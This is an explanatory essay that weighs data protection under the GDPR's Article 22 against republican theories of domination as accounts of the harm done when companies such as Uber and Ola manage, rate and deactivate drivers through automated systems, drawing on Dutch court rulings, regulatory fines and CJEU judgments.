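# Data protection and domination as accounts of harm when AI systems manage people

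## AI systems with authority over people, and two accounts of the harm

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's work, such as assigning tasks, setting pay, and rating, disciplining and dismissing workers. Ride-hailing and delivery companies developed it to run large workforces through a phone app, and employers in warehousing, hotels, health care and other sectors have since copied them. Dubal's *Data Laws at Work* (2025), a legal study of workers' digital rights under European law, distinguishes systems that monitor people (recording their speed, movement and behaviour) from systems that use those records to allocate jobs, set wages or end someone's employment. European law mostly treats the harm these systems can do to the people they manage as a misuse of personal data, while a tradition in political philosophy treats it as domination, which means exposure to a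 power one cannot control.

Suppose a driver finds work through Uber's app. Passengers rate her after each trip, her ratings drop, and the software blocks her account without any employee looking at the case. While blocked, she earns nothing from the app. *Automated decisions* (2026) describes blocks of this kind, which platforms call deactivations and which can be temporary or permanent. It is a notice from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, of a fine of nearly €825 million against Uber, which the company has appealed.

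On the data-protection account, the company wronged her in how it collected, used or explained information about her. It gathered the ratings and used them to block her without a human check, and it may never have told her that it worked this way. If a passenger left a malicious review, she had no chance to correct it before the block. The remedy is to show her the data and the reasoning, let her challenge errors, and have a person decide.

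On the power-based account, the company's power over the driver is itself the harm, whatever data the company uses. It can cut off her income on grounds that it sets and can change at any time, and she cannot stop it. This was true even when her ratings were excellent. If a conscientious employee reviewed every file, mistakes would be rarer, but she would still have no say over the grounds. Remedying the harm would require changing who controls the decision, for example by giving drivers a binding appeal to a body that the company does not run.

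Both accounts concern AI-mediated authority, the power to direct, judge, reward or sanction people through an AI system or other software. "Authority" here does not imply a right to that power. A company has this authority if its dispatch system stops offering jobs to people who refuse them. A music service that recommends songs influences its listeners but has no authority over them, because it cannot punish them for skipping a track. Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, list what managers traditionally control: the information workers receive, which tasks they do and how, and the assessment that leads to reward or punishment. Software can now do all of this, but Muldoon and Raekstad place the power with the owners and managers who design and deploy the system, and describe the result more as an enlargement of old powers than as a new kind of power.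 Employment law calls the core of those old powers managerial prerogative, the employer's recognised right to direct workers within the limits of law and contract.

### Data protection

Legal thinking about personal information began with privacy. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, alarmed by an intrusive press, argued for a right that would protect a person's private life. Information lost this protection once it left the private sphere. In 1967 the American scholar Alan Westin redefined privacy as control over information about oneself, which could apply wherever the information went.

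European legislators meanwhile worried more specifically about the central computer registers that governments were planning for whole populations. The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed the first national one in 1973. The idea of control entered German constitutional law in 1983, when the Federal Constitutional Court found a census law partly unconstitutional and recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people decide in principle about the disclosure and use of their own data. The court allowed a census but required limits on the purposes for which officials could use the answers, independent supervision, and duties to notify, delete and anonymise. Parliament rewrote the law, and the census took place in 1987.

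In *From Privacy to Infrastructure Regulation*, Yang and Yan (2026) argue from the history of data protection that it was never merely an extension of privacy. They compare it to traffic regulation, which permits movement on conditions and enforces them with licences, inspections and penalties. On this view, data protection covers information that isn't secret, such as a driver's star rating. It can also address harms to groups, which bears on the objection that it is too individualistic to deal with power. They concede that the system often works badly, with some national authorities lacking the staff and money to supervise companies before something goes wrong.

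The main European statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. It covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, who is called the data subject. The body that decides why and how to process the data is the controller. In the example, the driver is a data subject and Uber is a controller.

Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect them for stated purposes and not reuse them in incompatible ways, collect no more than they need, keep them accurate and secure, and delete them when they are no longer needed for those purposes. Controllers must also be able to prove that they do all this. Under Article 6, every use needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract, a legal duty or the controller's legitimate interests. Consent is a problematic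 basis at work because, as Dubal points out, a worker can hardly refuse monitoring without leaving the job. Dubal also points out that the law subordinates workers to firms, so rights designed for independent consumers suit workers badly. The GDPR's drafters recognised part of this problem and, in Article 88, allowed member states to make their own rules for employment.

Articles 13 to 15 cover what people are entitled to know. Article 13 requires a controller that collects data from people to tell them who it is, why it wants the data and how long it will keep them. Article 14 imposes similar duties when the data come from someone else, such as a passenger who leaves a review. Article 15 lets people ask whether a controller holds data about them and obtain a copy. When a controller makes decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles also entitle people to "meaningful information about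 the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Article 22, as quoted in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. A controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

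Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If one click from a clerk took a decision outside the article, any company could easily avoid it. The EU's data protection regulators therefore asked, in 2018 guidelines, for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result. But the article governs how a company reaches a decision, so a company can set a harsh ratings threshold, have a qualified employee apply it to every driver, and fall outside Article 22, though it still has duties of fairness and transparency.

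The wording of Article 22 may also change. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In a working text from May (Council of the EU, 2026), the member states redrafted the article, addressing whether a company may automate a decision that a human could equally well have taken. They settled their negotiating position on 21 October (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, 2026), but talks on the final law must wait for the European Parliament. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) puts Parliament's decision in February 2027.

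Article 35 requires a controller to carry out an impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. The controller must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and say how it will reduce them. Systematic scoring used in significant automated decisions is one of the cases that require an assessment. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. This comes closer than any other GDPR rule on automated decisions to giving workers a collective voice, but the controller writes the assessment and may reject the workers' views.

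### Domination

The power-based account comes from a philosophical tradition called republican, after the Roman republic rather than any modern party. Its best-known living exponent, the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, argues that freedom requires the absence of a master, however mild, and calls this freedom as non-domination. He developed the idea in opposition to freedom as non-interference, the view held by many liberals that people are free so far as nobody obstructs their choices. Pettit objects that, on this view, a slave whose master never gives an order counts as free for as long as the master refrains from interfering.

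In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit sets three conditions for one party to dominate another, which Luck quotes in *Freedom, AI and God* (2024). The first party has the capacity to interfere, it can do so on an arbitrary basis, and the interference would affect certain choices that the other is in a position to make. "Capacity" means that the power counts even if its holder never uses it. "Certain choices" means that domination can be limited to one part of life, as when a platform has power over someone's work but not her marriage. Domination also comes in degrees, since Pettit defines it as a matter of extent.

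In Pettit's later work, as Muldoon and Raekstad explain it, interference includes penalizing an option as well as removing it. Someone who could choose between X, Y and Z, and who now faces a penalty for choosing Z, has a choice between X, Y and a worse option that Pettit calls "Z-minus". This matters for app work, where companies stress that workers may decline any job. Suppose a driver who refuses a poorly paid trip then waits longer for the next offer. She can still refuse, but the company has made refusing a worse option, and if she has no control over that penalty, the company dominates her to that extent.

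Most of the difficulty lies in the word "arbitrary". In 1997 Pettit used it to mean, roughly, that nothing forces the powerful party to take account of the interests and opinions of those it affects. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he preferred to speak of uncontrolled interference, which in the passage Luck quotes means interference "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". "Arbitrary" had misled readers because in ordinary speech an arbitrary act follows no rule, and interference can follow a rule exactly while the person affected has no control over it. The newer term also makes clear that interference can occur without domination. In Pettit's example, a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. When the friend refuses to hand over the key that evening, he interferes, but on the man's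 own terms.

A master's kindness does not end his domination, because even if he interferes only for your benefit, he acts on his own view of what benefits you. Pettit calls such paternalism "an exemplar of domination". He also uses the image of a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider can pick up the reins at any moment. *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) gives a case from outside employment. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he polled its users on several questions, including whether he should step down as its head, and promised to abide by the results. He lost that vote and gave up the post of chief executive some months later, but he still owned the company. Hoeksema argues that such owners may consult the interests of users and employees but do not have to. Musk could call, ignore or abolish the polls,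 so the voters had influence only as long as he allowed it.

The American philosopher Frank Lovett defines domination differently in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010). People suffer domination, he argues, to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. The harder it is for them to leave, the worse the domination. Lovett also defines "arbitrary" more formally than Pettit does. Power is arbitrary to the extent that it lacks effective external constraint by rules, procedures or goals that everyone concerned knows about. The people under the power need not control these constraints.

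This disagreement matters for algorithmic management because software always follows some rule. If a platform publishes the exact rating below which it closes an account, and a court will hold it to that figure, the threat of deactivation for low ratings is largely no longer arbitrary on Lovett's definition. It is still arbitrary on Pettit's, because drivers had no part in setting the figure and cannot change it. If the platform instead keeps the figure secret, or can change it overnight, its power is arbitrary on both definitions. A rule that the company can rewrite whenever it likes does not bind the company, however faithfully the software applies it. Arnold and Harris (2017), whom Luck quotes, combine the two ideas. They treat power as arbitrary insofar as it is not reliably constrained by rules and procedures that give the affected person control over its exercise. That definition suits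 work well, since one can check whether a worker has a rule or procedure that she can actually use.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, reply that their view can also explain what is wrong with living under a master, because freedom depends on how likely interference is as well as on whether it has happened. A master who might interfere makes his slave less free today, in proportion to the risk. The two sides still disagree about a master who is almost certain never to interfere. Carter and Kramer would say that his slave is very nearly free, and Pettit that the slave is not free at all in the choices the master could override. A driver on a platform that rarely deactivates anyone is in a milder version of that position, and whether she has a complaint depends on which side is right.

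Another worry is that the domination account applies too widely. Muldoon and Raekstad draw on the labour republicans of the nineteenth century, who found domination throughout wage work because workers must work for some employer, bargain from a weak position and take orders once hired. Better pay does not change this. If every employer dominates, calling an app dominating does not identify what is wrong with that app in particular, and a regulator who wants to impose a fine needs something more definite. Republicans can answer that domination has degrees and that the app increases it. Muldoon and Raekstad define algorithmic domination as subjection to a dominating power whose operations an algorithm directly determines, in whole or in part, and they suggest that workers who take instructions from software may have less room to negotiate than workers who take them from a supervisor. This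 answer depends on comparing software with human supervisors, which requires evidence from actual workplaces.

### Two tests

The two accounts agree in the worst cases. A company that blocks people because of a secret score both mishandles data and exercises unchecked power, so such a case cannot show which of the two causes the harm. One way to find out is to remove one, keep the other the same, and ask whether the harm remains.

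The data-removal test removes the personal data but keeps the power. Suppose Uber kept no ratings or trip histories and closed one in a hundred driver accounts at random each month. A driver who lost her account would lose the same income as before and have as little recourse, but she would be spared the judgment of strangers and any false suspicion of fraud. Her lost income and helplessness therefore do not depend on the data, although the unjust accusation does. Foremen provide a rougher historical version of the test, because they hired and fired workers at will long before anyone kept a database on them.

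The GDPR is broad enough to cover even the lottery, since an account number identifies its holder and is therefore personal data. But the test is about where the harm comes from. If the only personal data left is the number on the closed account, a rule about handling that number may give the driver grounds to sue without describing what went wrong.

In the power-removal test, the company still collects every rating and location, but it can no longer use them to direct, reward or punish anyone, or can do so only under procedures that the drivers control. Muldoon and Raekstad discuss a real arrangement of the second kind, the platform co-operative, in which the workers own the app, and they suggest that it might use algorithms to organise work without domination. Some harms would remain even then. Location records could still reveal where a driver sleeps, worships or sees a doctor, thieves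 could still steal them, and ratings could still be inaccurate. The power-based account has trouble explaining these harms unless it stretches "power" to cover anyone who knows something about you, which would in effect make it a theory of privacy.

Data and power cannot always be separated, because data can be what the power consists of. Muldoon and Raekstad note that only a handful of human managers at Uber oversee thousands of drivers around the world, and that software lets a company intervene in details that no human supervisor could follow. Much of that control would be impossible without the data, so we cannot remove the data and assume the power stays the same. In such cases a strict limit on data collection also limits power, and the data-protection account deserves credit for addressing the harm in this way. It deserves less credit if the company can control people just as much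 without personal data, for instance by adjusting pay using general demand figures that concern no identifiable person.

Each test also requires some agreement on what counts as harm, and either side could define harm in a way that favours its own account. A republican who counts exposure to unchecked power as a harm in itself will find harm wherever that power remains, and a data lawyer who counts opaque processing as a harm in itself will find it wherever processing remains opaque. A fairer test begins with losses that both recognise, such as weeks without income, a false accusation, injury from working too fast, or pay too unpredictable to plan a household on. Once it is clear which of these losses remain in each test, the contested harms can be added, and whoever relies on them has to explain why a driver who has lost nothing else should mind.

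## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

In September 2020 Uber told Abdifatah Abdalla, a London minicab driver, that it was closing his account because of "evidence indicating fraudulent application activity". Hills (2021) reported for ITV News, in *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, that the app had detected two attempts to get into his account from two devices far apart, and that Uber accused him of sharing the account. He denied this, and Uber showed him no evidence. Uber also reported him to Transport for London, which licenses the city's minicab drivers. In October it ordered him to return his licence, so he also lost his work on the rival apps Kapten and Bolt.

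In those years Uber's software could block a driver for suspected fraud or for low ratings. The fraud program, ERAF, checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary on the later court case. Sterling reported for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber automatically suspended drivers when its systems flagged them for taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Uber says it never permanently closed an account for fraud before staff had reviewed the case.

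The Dutch data protection regulator found that Uber's system suspended a driver's account when passenger ratings fell too low and closed it permanently if they stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent closures. Because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing, the legal dispute has mostly been about whether a person was involved, and how much.

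### The Amsterdam judgments

Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so drivers from Britain and Portugal sued there. The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British union, brought one case for six drivers, including Abdalla. Uber did not appear, and on 24 February 2021 the Amsterdam District Court gave judgment by default. It held that Uber had dismissed the six by solely automated decisions and annulled those decisions. The court ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber said that it had heard of the case only in April, and the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, replied that bailiffs had served the papers at its headquarters. The court accepted the claim without hearing Uber's side, so the ruling is poor evidence of how Uber made its decisions.

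A few weeks later the same court found for Uber in a contested case involving four drivers, three from Britain and one from Lisbon. Uber had accused them of, among other things, irregular trips and using software to manipulate its app. It told the court that its program only raised a signal, that a specialised team then investigated, and that two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. The court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention", as quoted by the Dutch law firm De Clercq.

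The ruling depended largely on a procedural rule. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that in Dutch civil cases a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description of its team. They probably could have said little against it, because Uber had dismissed them by message and the team worked in Kraków. Gellert et al. thought the case clear-cut at the time, because a whole team had taken the decisions, but they added that European regulators treat a decision as automated if employees merely rubber-stamp it.

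On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for three of the four drivers. Uber again relied on its two reviewers, whose protocols required them to consider other facts besides the software's output. This time the court wanted to know what the reviewers had done, and Uber did not explain how they had influenced the decisions. Uber had not contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. It also had not made clear "the qualifications and level of knowledge of the employees", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had seen no example of the team talking to a suspended driver and then deciding, based on that conversation, whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers, quotes the court as saying that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic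 act".

The fourth driver lost. Nobody disputed Uber's statement that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, so the court found real human involvement plausible. Uber called the overall result disappointing and said the court had overlooked its "robust processes". It also pointed out that the rulings concerned only a few drivers it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

Uber gave the two courts much the same account of its team, but the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result because it expected Uber to show that the review was real. That expectation matters a great deal because drivers cannot see the review as Uber can, so few could prove that nobody read their files.

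The Court of Appeal also ordered Uber to explain to the three drivers how it had reached its decisions. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that on 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had given only one of them a sufficient explanation. Uber owed €4,000 for every day of delay, with no upper limit, which by then came to €584,000. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had sent the drivers more information about its human review, which the higher court had already dismissed, and had argued again that the decisions were not automated. The judge thought it possible that Uber was "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model. The money was due to the drivers as a penalty for Uber's failure to explain itself, not as compensation for the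 work they had lost.

### The French complaint and the fine

Meanwhile, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, in 2020 on behalf of a much larger group of 171 Uber drivers. It extended the complaint in 2021. The GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated. The CNIL worked with it on the evidence and the draft decision.

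The Dutch authority dealt with the drivers' complaints in separate decisions. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and another €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the European Union. On 17 August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for blocking drivers through solely automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling them too little about those decisions. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

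The CNIL's notice refers to a "complete absence of human intervention", which goes further than the Court of Appeal did in 2023 because the two bodies examined different stages of the process. The court looked at permanent closures for fraud, where Uber could at least point to two employees. The CNIL looked at the suspensions that followed a fraud flag, and at temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings. In those cases it found nobody whose competence or authority it could assess. Monique Verdier, the CNIL's deputy chair, said that drivers had lost their income "from one moment to the next".

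Uber has appealed. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that drivers could dispute them. It also argues that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (ABC News, 2026) quotes the company's statement to the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

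This defence is partly convincing. A company that suspects a driver of cheating passengers has a reason to act before a reviewer is free, and a suspension that a person lifts the next morning costs the driver a day's income. The same reasoning does not apply to ratings, which fall slowly enough for a person to review them first. The figure of 126 makes the harm look small, but it also means that a person could have reviewed every case at a rate of two or three a week for the whole of Europe.

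European regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, and PPC Land, a trade publication, calculates that the fine was about 1.85% of that. The amount therefore has more to do with deterring a company of Uber's size than with what 171 drivers lost.

### What counts as a human decision

Regulators require a reviewer with the competence and authority to change the result. The Amsterdam rulings add that the company must be able to show that the review affected its decisions, and that it helps a great deal if the reviewer has heard the driver. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 also requires reviewers to overrule the algorithm when the case calls for it.

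A company might try to escape these rules by having one firm calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a private German company, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns a woman, OQ, who failed to get a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

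If that argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to give OQ an explanation, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the lender could not have explained a score whose workings it did not know. The German court that referred the case called this a gap in legal protection. The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as the automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU relied on the German court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes this passage.

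For people who work through apps, the SCHUFA ruling matters most where a platform buys a risk score from another firm, such as one that checks drivers' identities, and has its own staff make the final decision. Their involvement may not be enough to keep the score outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The judgment does not settle how the same reasoning applies within a single company, though a reviewer who follows an in-house fraud score in almost all cases is in much the same position as the bank in SCHUFA.

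"Almost all cases" also suggests that a regulator could measure how often reviewers overrule the software. The figure would be useful but ambiguous, because reviewers would agree with nearly every flag if they were rubber-stamping or if the software were nearly always right. To tell which, a regulator would have to know whether the reviewers had any evidence besides the flag. An interview with the driver provides such evidence, which may be why it counted for so much in the one case that Uber won.

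### If a person had signed every block

If an Uber employee with full discretion had examined each flagged or low-rated driver and signed each block from 2018, Uber would not have breached Article 22. Much of the finding about missing information would not have been made either, because the duty to explain the logic of a decision applies mainly to decisions that Article 22 covers. The drivers would be worse off in one respect, because they would have less right to an explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the appeal rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting that right to solely automated decisions, since an algorithm can be crucial to a decision that a person formally takes.

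Human review would protect drivers from some mistakes. A reviewer who telephoned Abdalla could have asked about the two devices before the accusation reached Transport for London. But his case also shows that a person's involvement can offer little protection. Officials at Transport for London, a public body, were free to doubt Uber's report, yet they took away his licence on the basis of it. He got it back in April 2021 by appealing to a magistrates' court, which neither Uber nor the licensing officials controlled. The chairman of the bench criticised the officials' readiness to accept Uber's evidence and concluded that "no investigation has taken place".

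This is one case, and it also supports the data-protection account. The driver lost his work with Kapten and Bolt because Uber gave a licensing authority possibly false information about him, and data law is meant to keep such information accurate and let people correct errors. Uber's power over its own app could not have caused that loss.

A reviewer offers less protection when the data are correct. Suppose a driver's passengers did give her low marks. The reviewer can confirm the average, and a conscientious one might ask whether the marks reflect prejudice or a run of bad luck. But if Uber's protocols require deactivation below a set average, the reviewer's approval makes no difference to her. The closest real case to the thought experiment is the driver whom Uber interviewed before closing the account. The court found it plausible that a human had made that decision, and the account stayed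 closed. That may have been the right outcome, but Article 22 does not require anyone to check whether it was.

On the republican account, a manager with full discretion to dismiss or spare drivers is the standard example of a master. By Frank Lovett's standard of known and effective rules, a published rating threshold that software applies to every driver could be less arbitrary than a manager's judgment. Adding human review therefore reduces domination only if the reviewer is also constrained, such as by a duty to give written reasons or by an appeal to someone outside the company.

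Still, Article 22 comes closer than any other part of the GDPR to limiting power itself. Most data rules require information to be accurate, necessary and secure, but Article 22 restricts what a company may do to people, so a company can breach it even with perfect data. The Dutch authority did not have to prove that any rating was wrong. Uber cannot rewrite the article as it can its own protocols, and drivers can invoke it in court, as three did successfully. On Lovett's definition, an enforceable rule of this kind makes Uber's power less arbitrary, whatever the rule was meant to protect.

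Muldoon and Raekstad point out that a handful of managers at Uber can oversee thousands of drivers, which is possible because software acts without them. If every block needs a competent person who has time to hear the driver, the company must also spend more on staff to block more drivers. This limits the scale of its authority, and a lawyer can secure that limit without mentioning domination.

The limit has two weaknesses. The company chooses, pays and instructs the reviewer, and legislators can loosen the limit. PPC Land observes that the Uber case would have looked different under the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal for Article 22.

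In 2021, 126 drivers lost their accounts under the rating rule. Hills puts the number of Uber drivers in the UK alone at 70,000, so even if the rule had covered only that many, it would have removed fewer than one in 500. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer hold that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, the average driver lost very little freedom, but a driver just above the threshold lost a good deal. Philip Pettit would count every driver whom Uber could remove as dominated. He could add that the number may be low because the threat works. Drivers who know that bad reviews can end their income have a reason to put up with rude or dangerous passengers, and those who do so don't appear in the count. Surveys could show how many do, but neither the courts nor the regulator needed to know.

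One complaint did address the terms on which Uber exercises its power, and it did not rest on data law. In April 2021 the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers, a trade union, complained to the Dutch National Contact Point, which hears allegations that multinationals have disregarded the OECD's guidelines for responsible business. According to the OECD's record of the case, the contact point found in May 2025 that Uber's deactivations fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and effective complaints procedures, and it mentioned alleged racial bias. It also found that Uber had not sufficiently involved drivers and their representatives in decisions about their rights and working conditions. A republican would make similar criticisms. But mediation never started, because the two sides could not agree on its terms. The contact point could only issue recommendations, whereas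 the data protection authority could impose a heavy fine, though for a narrower wrong.

### Delay and compensation

A driver whom the software blocked in 2018 waited eight years for the regulator to condemn the practice. By the time of the fine, the French complaint was six years old and Uber had already stopped blocking drivers this way. The complaint and the lawsuits may have prompted that change, in which case the law helped drivers well before the fine, though not those who were already out of work.

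Uber is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines that authorities had announced. Even if Uber's appeal fails, the money will go to the state, and the fines will not restore drivers' accounts or compensate them for lost weeks of work. The default judgment of 2021 gave the drivers a stronger remedy because it annulled their dismissals and ordered Uber to reopen their accounts within days, though the court reached it without hearing Uber.

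The fine gave the drivers an official finding they can build on. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that had helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters that it was preparing a class action for compensation. A foundation, WIE International, has begun a separate collective action against Uber that concerns the drivers' pay. To win compensation, drivers will have to put a figure on their losses, and the two accounts of the harm lead to different sums. On the data protection account, the wrong was the missing human check, so Uber can reply that a reviewer would have blocked most of the same drivers anyway and that it owes them little. That reply fails on the domination account, where the wrong was that Uber could cut off drivers' income on its own terms, but no provision of the GDPR sets a sum for that wrong.

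## What drivers learned when they won an explanation

A driver who wants to overturn a decision, or to claim money for it, first has to find out how the company made it. Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in Britain, docked one driver about £30 because its software had classed some of his trips as invalid. When he objected, Ola told him that the process was automated, that nobody intervened in it and that the company could not reverse the deductions. In this reply, which ADCU's *App Drivers & Couriers Union takes legal action against Ola* quotes, Ola did not name any rule that the trips had broken.

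In the summer of 2020 he and two other Ola drivers asked the company for the personal data it held on them. They thought the answer was incomplete and went to the Amsterdam District Court, where a group of Uber drivers brought a similar case. The Ola drivers wanted their "fraud probability score", Ola's estimate of how likely each of them was to cheat, and their "earning profile", which influenced the work they got. They also wanted to know how Ola assigned trips. The Uber drivers asked about batched matching, Uber's software for pairing drivers with passengers, and upfront pricing, its software for pricing each trip in advance.

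The drivers were open about wanting the data for more than correcting errors. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* (2021), they meant to work out what minimum wage the companies might owe them, and to "organise themselves and build collective bargaining power". Ola called this an abuse of data protection rights. The court disagreed, holding that people need not give a reason for requesting their data and that a company alleging abuse must prove it. Workers can therefore use a GDPR request to collect evidence for an employment dispute.

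### What the courts granted

Anyone may see their data, but in March 2021 the District Court required an explanation of the logic behind decisions only when they were solely automated and had significant effects. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Ola had to hand over the data behind the ratings, with passengers' identities removed, and the data it used for the fraud score, the earning profile and Guardian, its system for detecting irregularities. Ola did not have to explain how it turned these data into scores, because, as Gellert and colleagues report, the court thought the drivers had not proved that the systems affected them significantly. The court found that Ola's document "How we process your data" gave enough information about how it matched drivers with passengers.

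The exception was the system of penalties and deductions that had cost the driver his £30. The software made these deductions without anyone at Ola reviewing them first, and they reduced what drivers were entitled to under their agreement. Ola therefore had to tell the drivers the main criteria and the role each played, so that they could check whether the deductions were correct. Gellert and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which a European court had recognised a right to such an explanation.

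The Uber drivers won much less. BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access* reports that the court refused most of the requests from the ten drivers in that case and held that they had not adequately explained why automated matching affected them significantly. In Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain their data, complain that drivers had to show they were subject to automated decisions before they could demand transparency about them. A driver who does not know how a system works will find that hard to show.

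The Court of Appeal removed most of this obstacle on 4 April 2023, the same day it ruled on the dismissed drivers. It held that Article 22 covered Ola's fraud score, earning profile and allocation of trips, as well as Uber's matching, pricing and ratings. It rejected Ola's argument that only a decision following from a score could count, because the score itself resulted from solely automated processing and significantly affected the driver. The CJEU reasoned similarly about credit scores in the SCHUFA case eight months later.

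The appeal judges also ruled that companies had to disclose the factors they took into account and the relative weight of each "at an aggregate level", in Metikoš's account of the Dutch text, and that the information had to be complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision. Sandra Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR requires only a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decisions about individuals. Metikoš reads the judgment as requiring a real explanation, though only for solely automated decisions. The Austrian regulator had gone further in 2020 and ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

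Both companies argued that the information was a trade secret. Uber said that competitors could exploit it and that drivers could use it to get round its systems. Dutch law lets a company refuse a request when refusal is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The court held that withholding everything did not meet this test, since the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets. Uber's concern about drivers was reasonable, because if it published the exact pattern that triggers a fraud check, dishonest drivers would stay just short of it. Aggregate weights are a reasonable compromise. They could show a driver that cancelled trips count heavily against her without revealing how many trigger a check, but she could not then verify that the software had counted correctly.

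The CJEU took up the same questions in February 2025, in a dispute about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator had refused a customer after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating firm, automatically assessed the customer's credit as insufficient. An Austrian court had already ruled that the firm owed the customer an explanation, but the court that had to enforce the ruling did not know what to demand. According to the press release, Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm alone is not enough, since few people could understand it.

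The driver who lost £30 could use this standard. Ola would have to tell him which records of his trips had counted against him and how, and perhaps what would have made those trips valid. If Ola pleaded a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh his interests against the company's, but few drivers would go through that procedure for £30. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Metikoš calls the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment a pyrrhic victory because it does not require companies to disclose in-depth technical information and makes the weighing of secrets burdensome.

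### What the companies handed over

Dubal's *Data Laws at Work* treats the Ola and Uber cases as a natural experiment on whether data rights help workers. The drivers had a union, a specialist non-profit and capable lawyers, and they won on appeal. Yet Dubal finds that winning did little to stop dismissals and suspensions that drivers consider arbitrary, or to end unequal and unpredictable pay.

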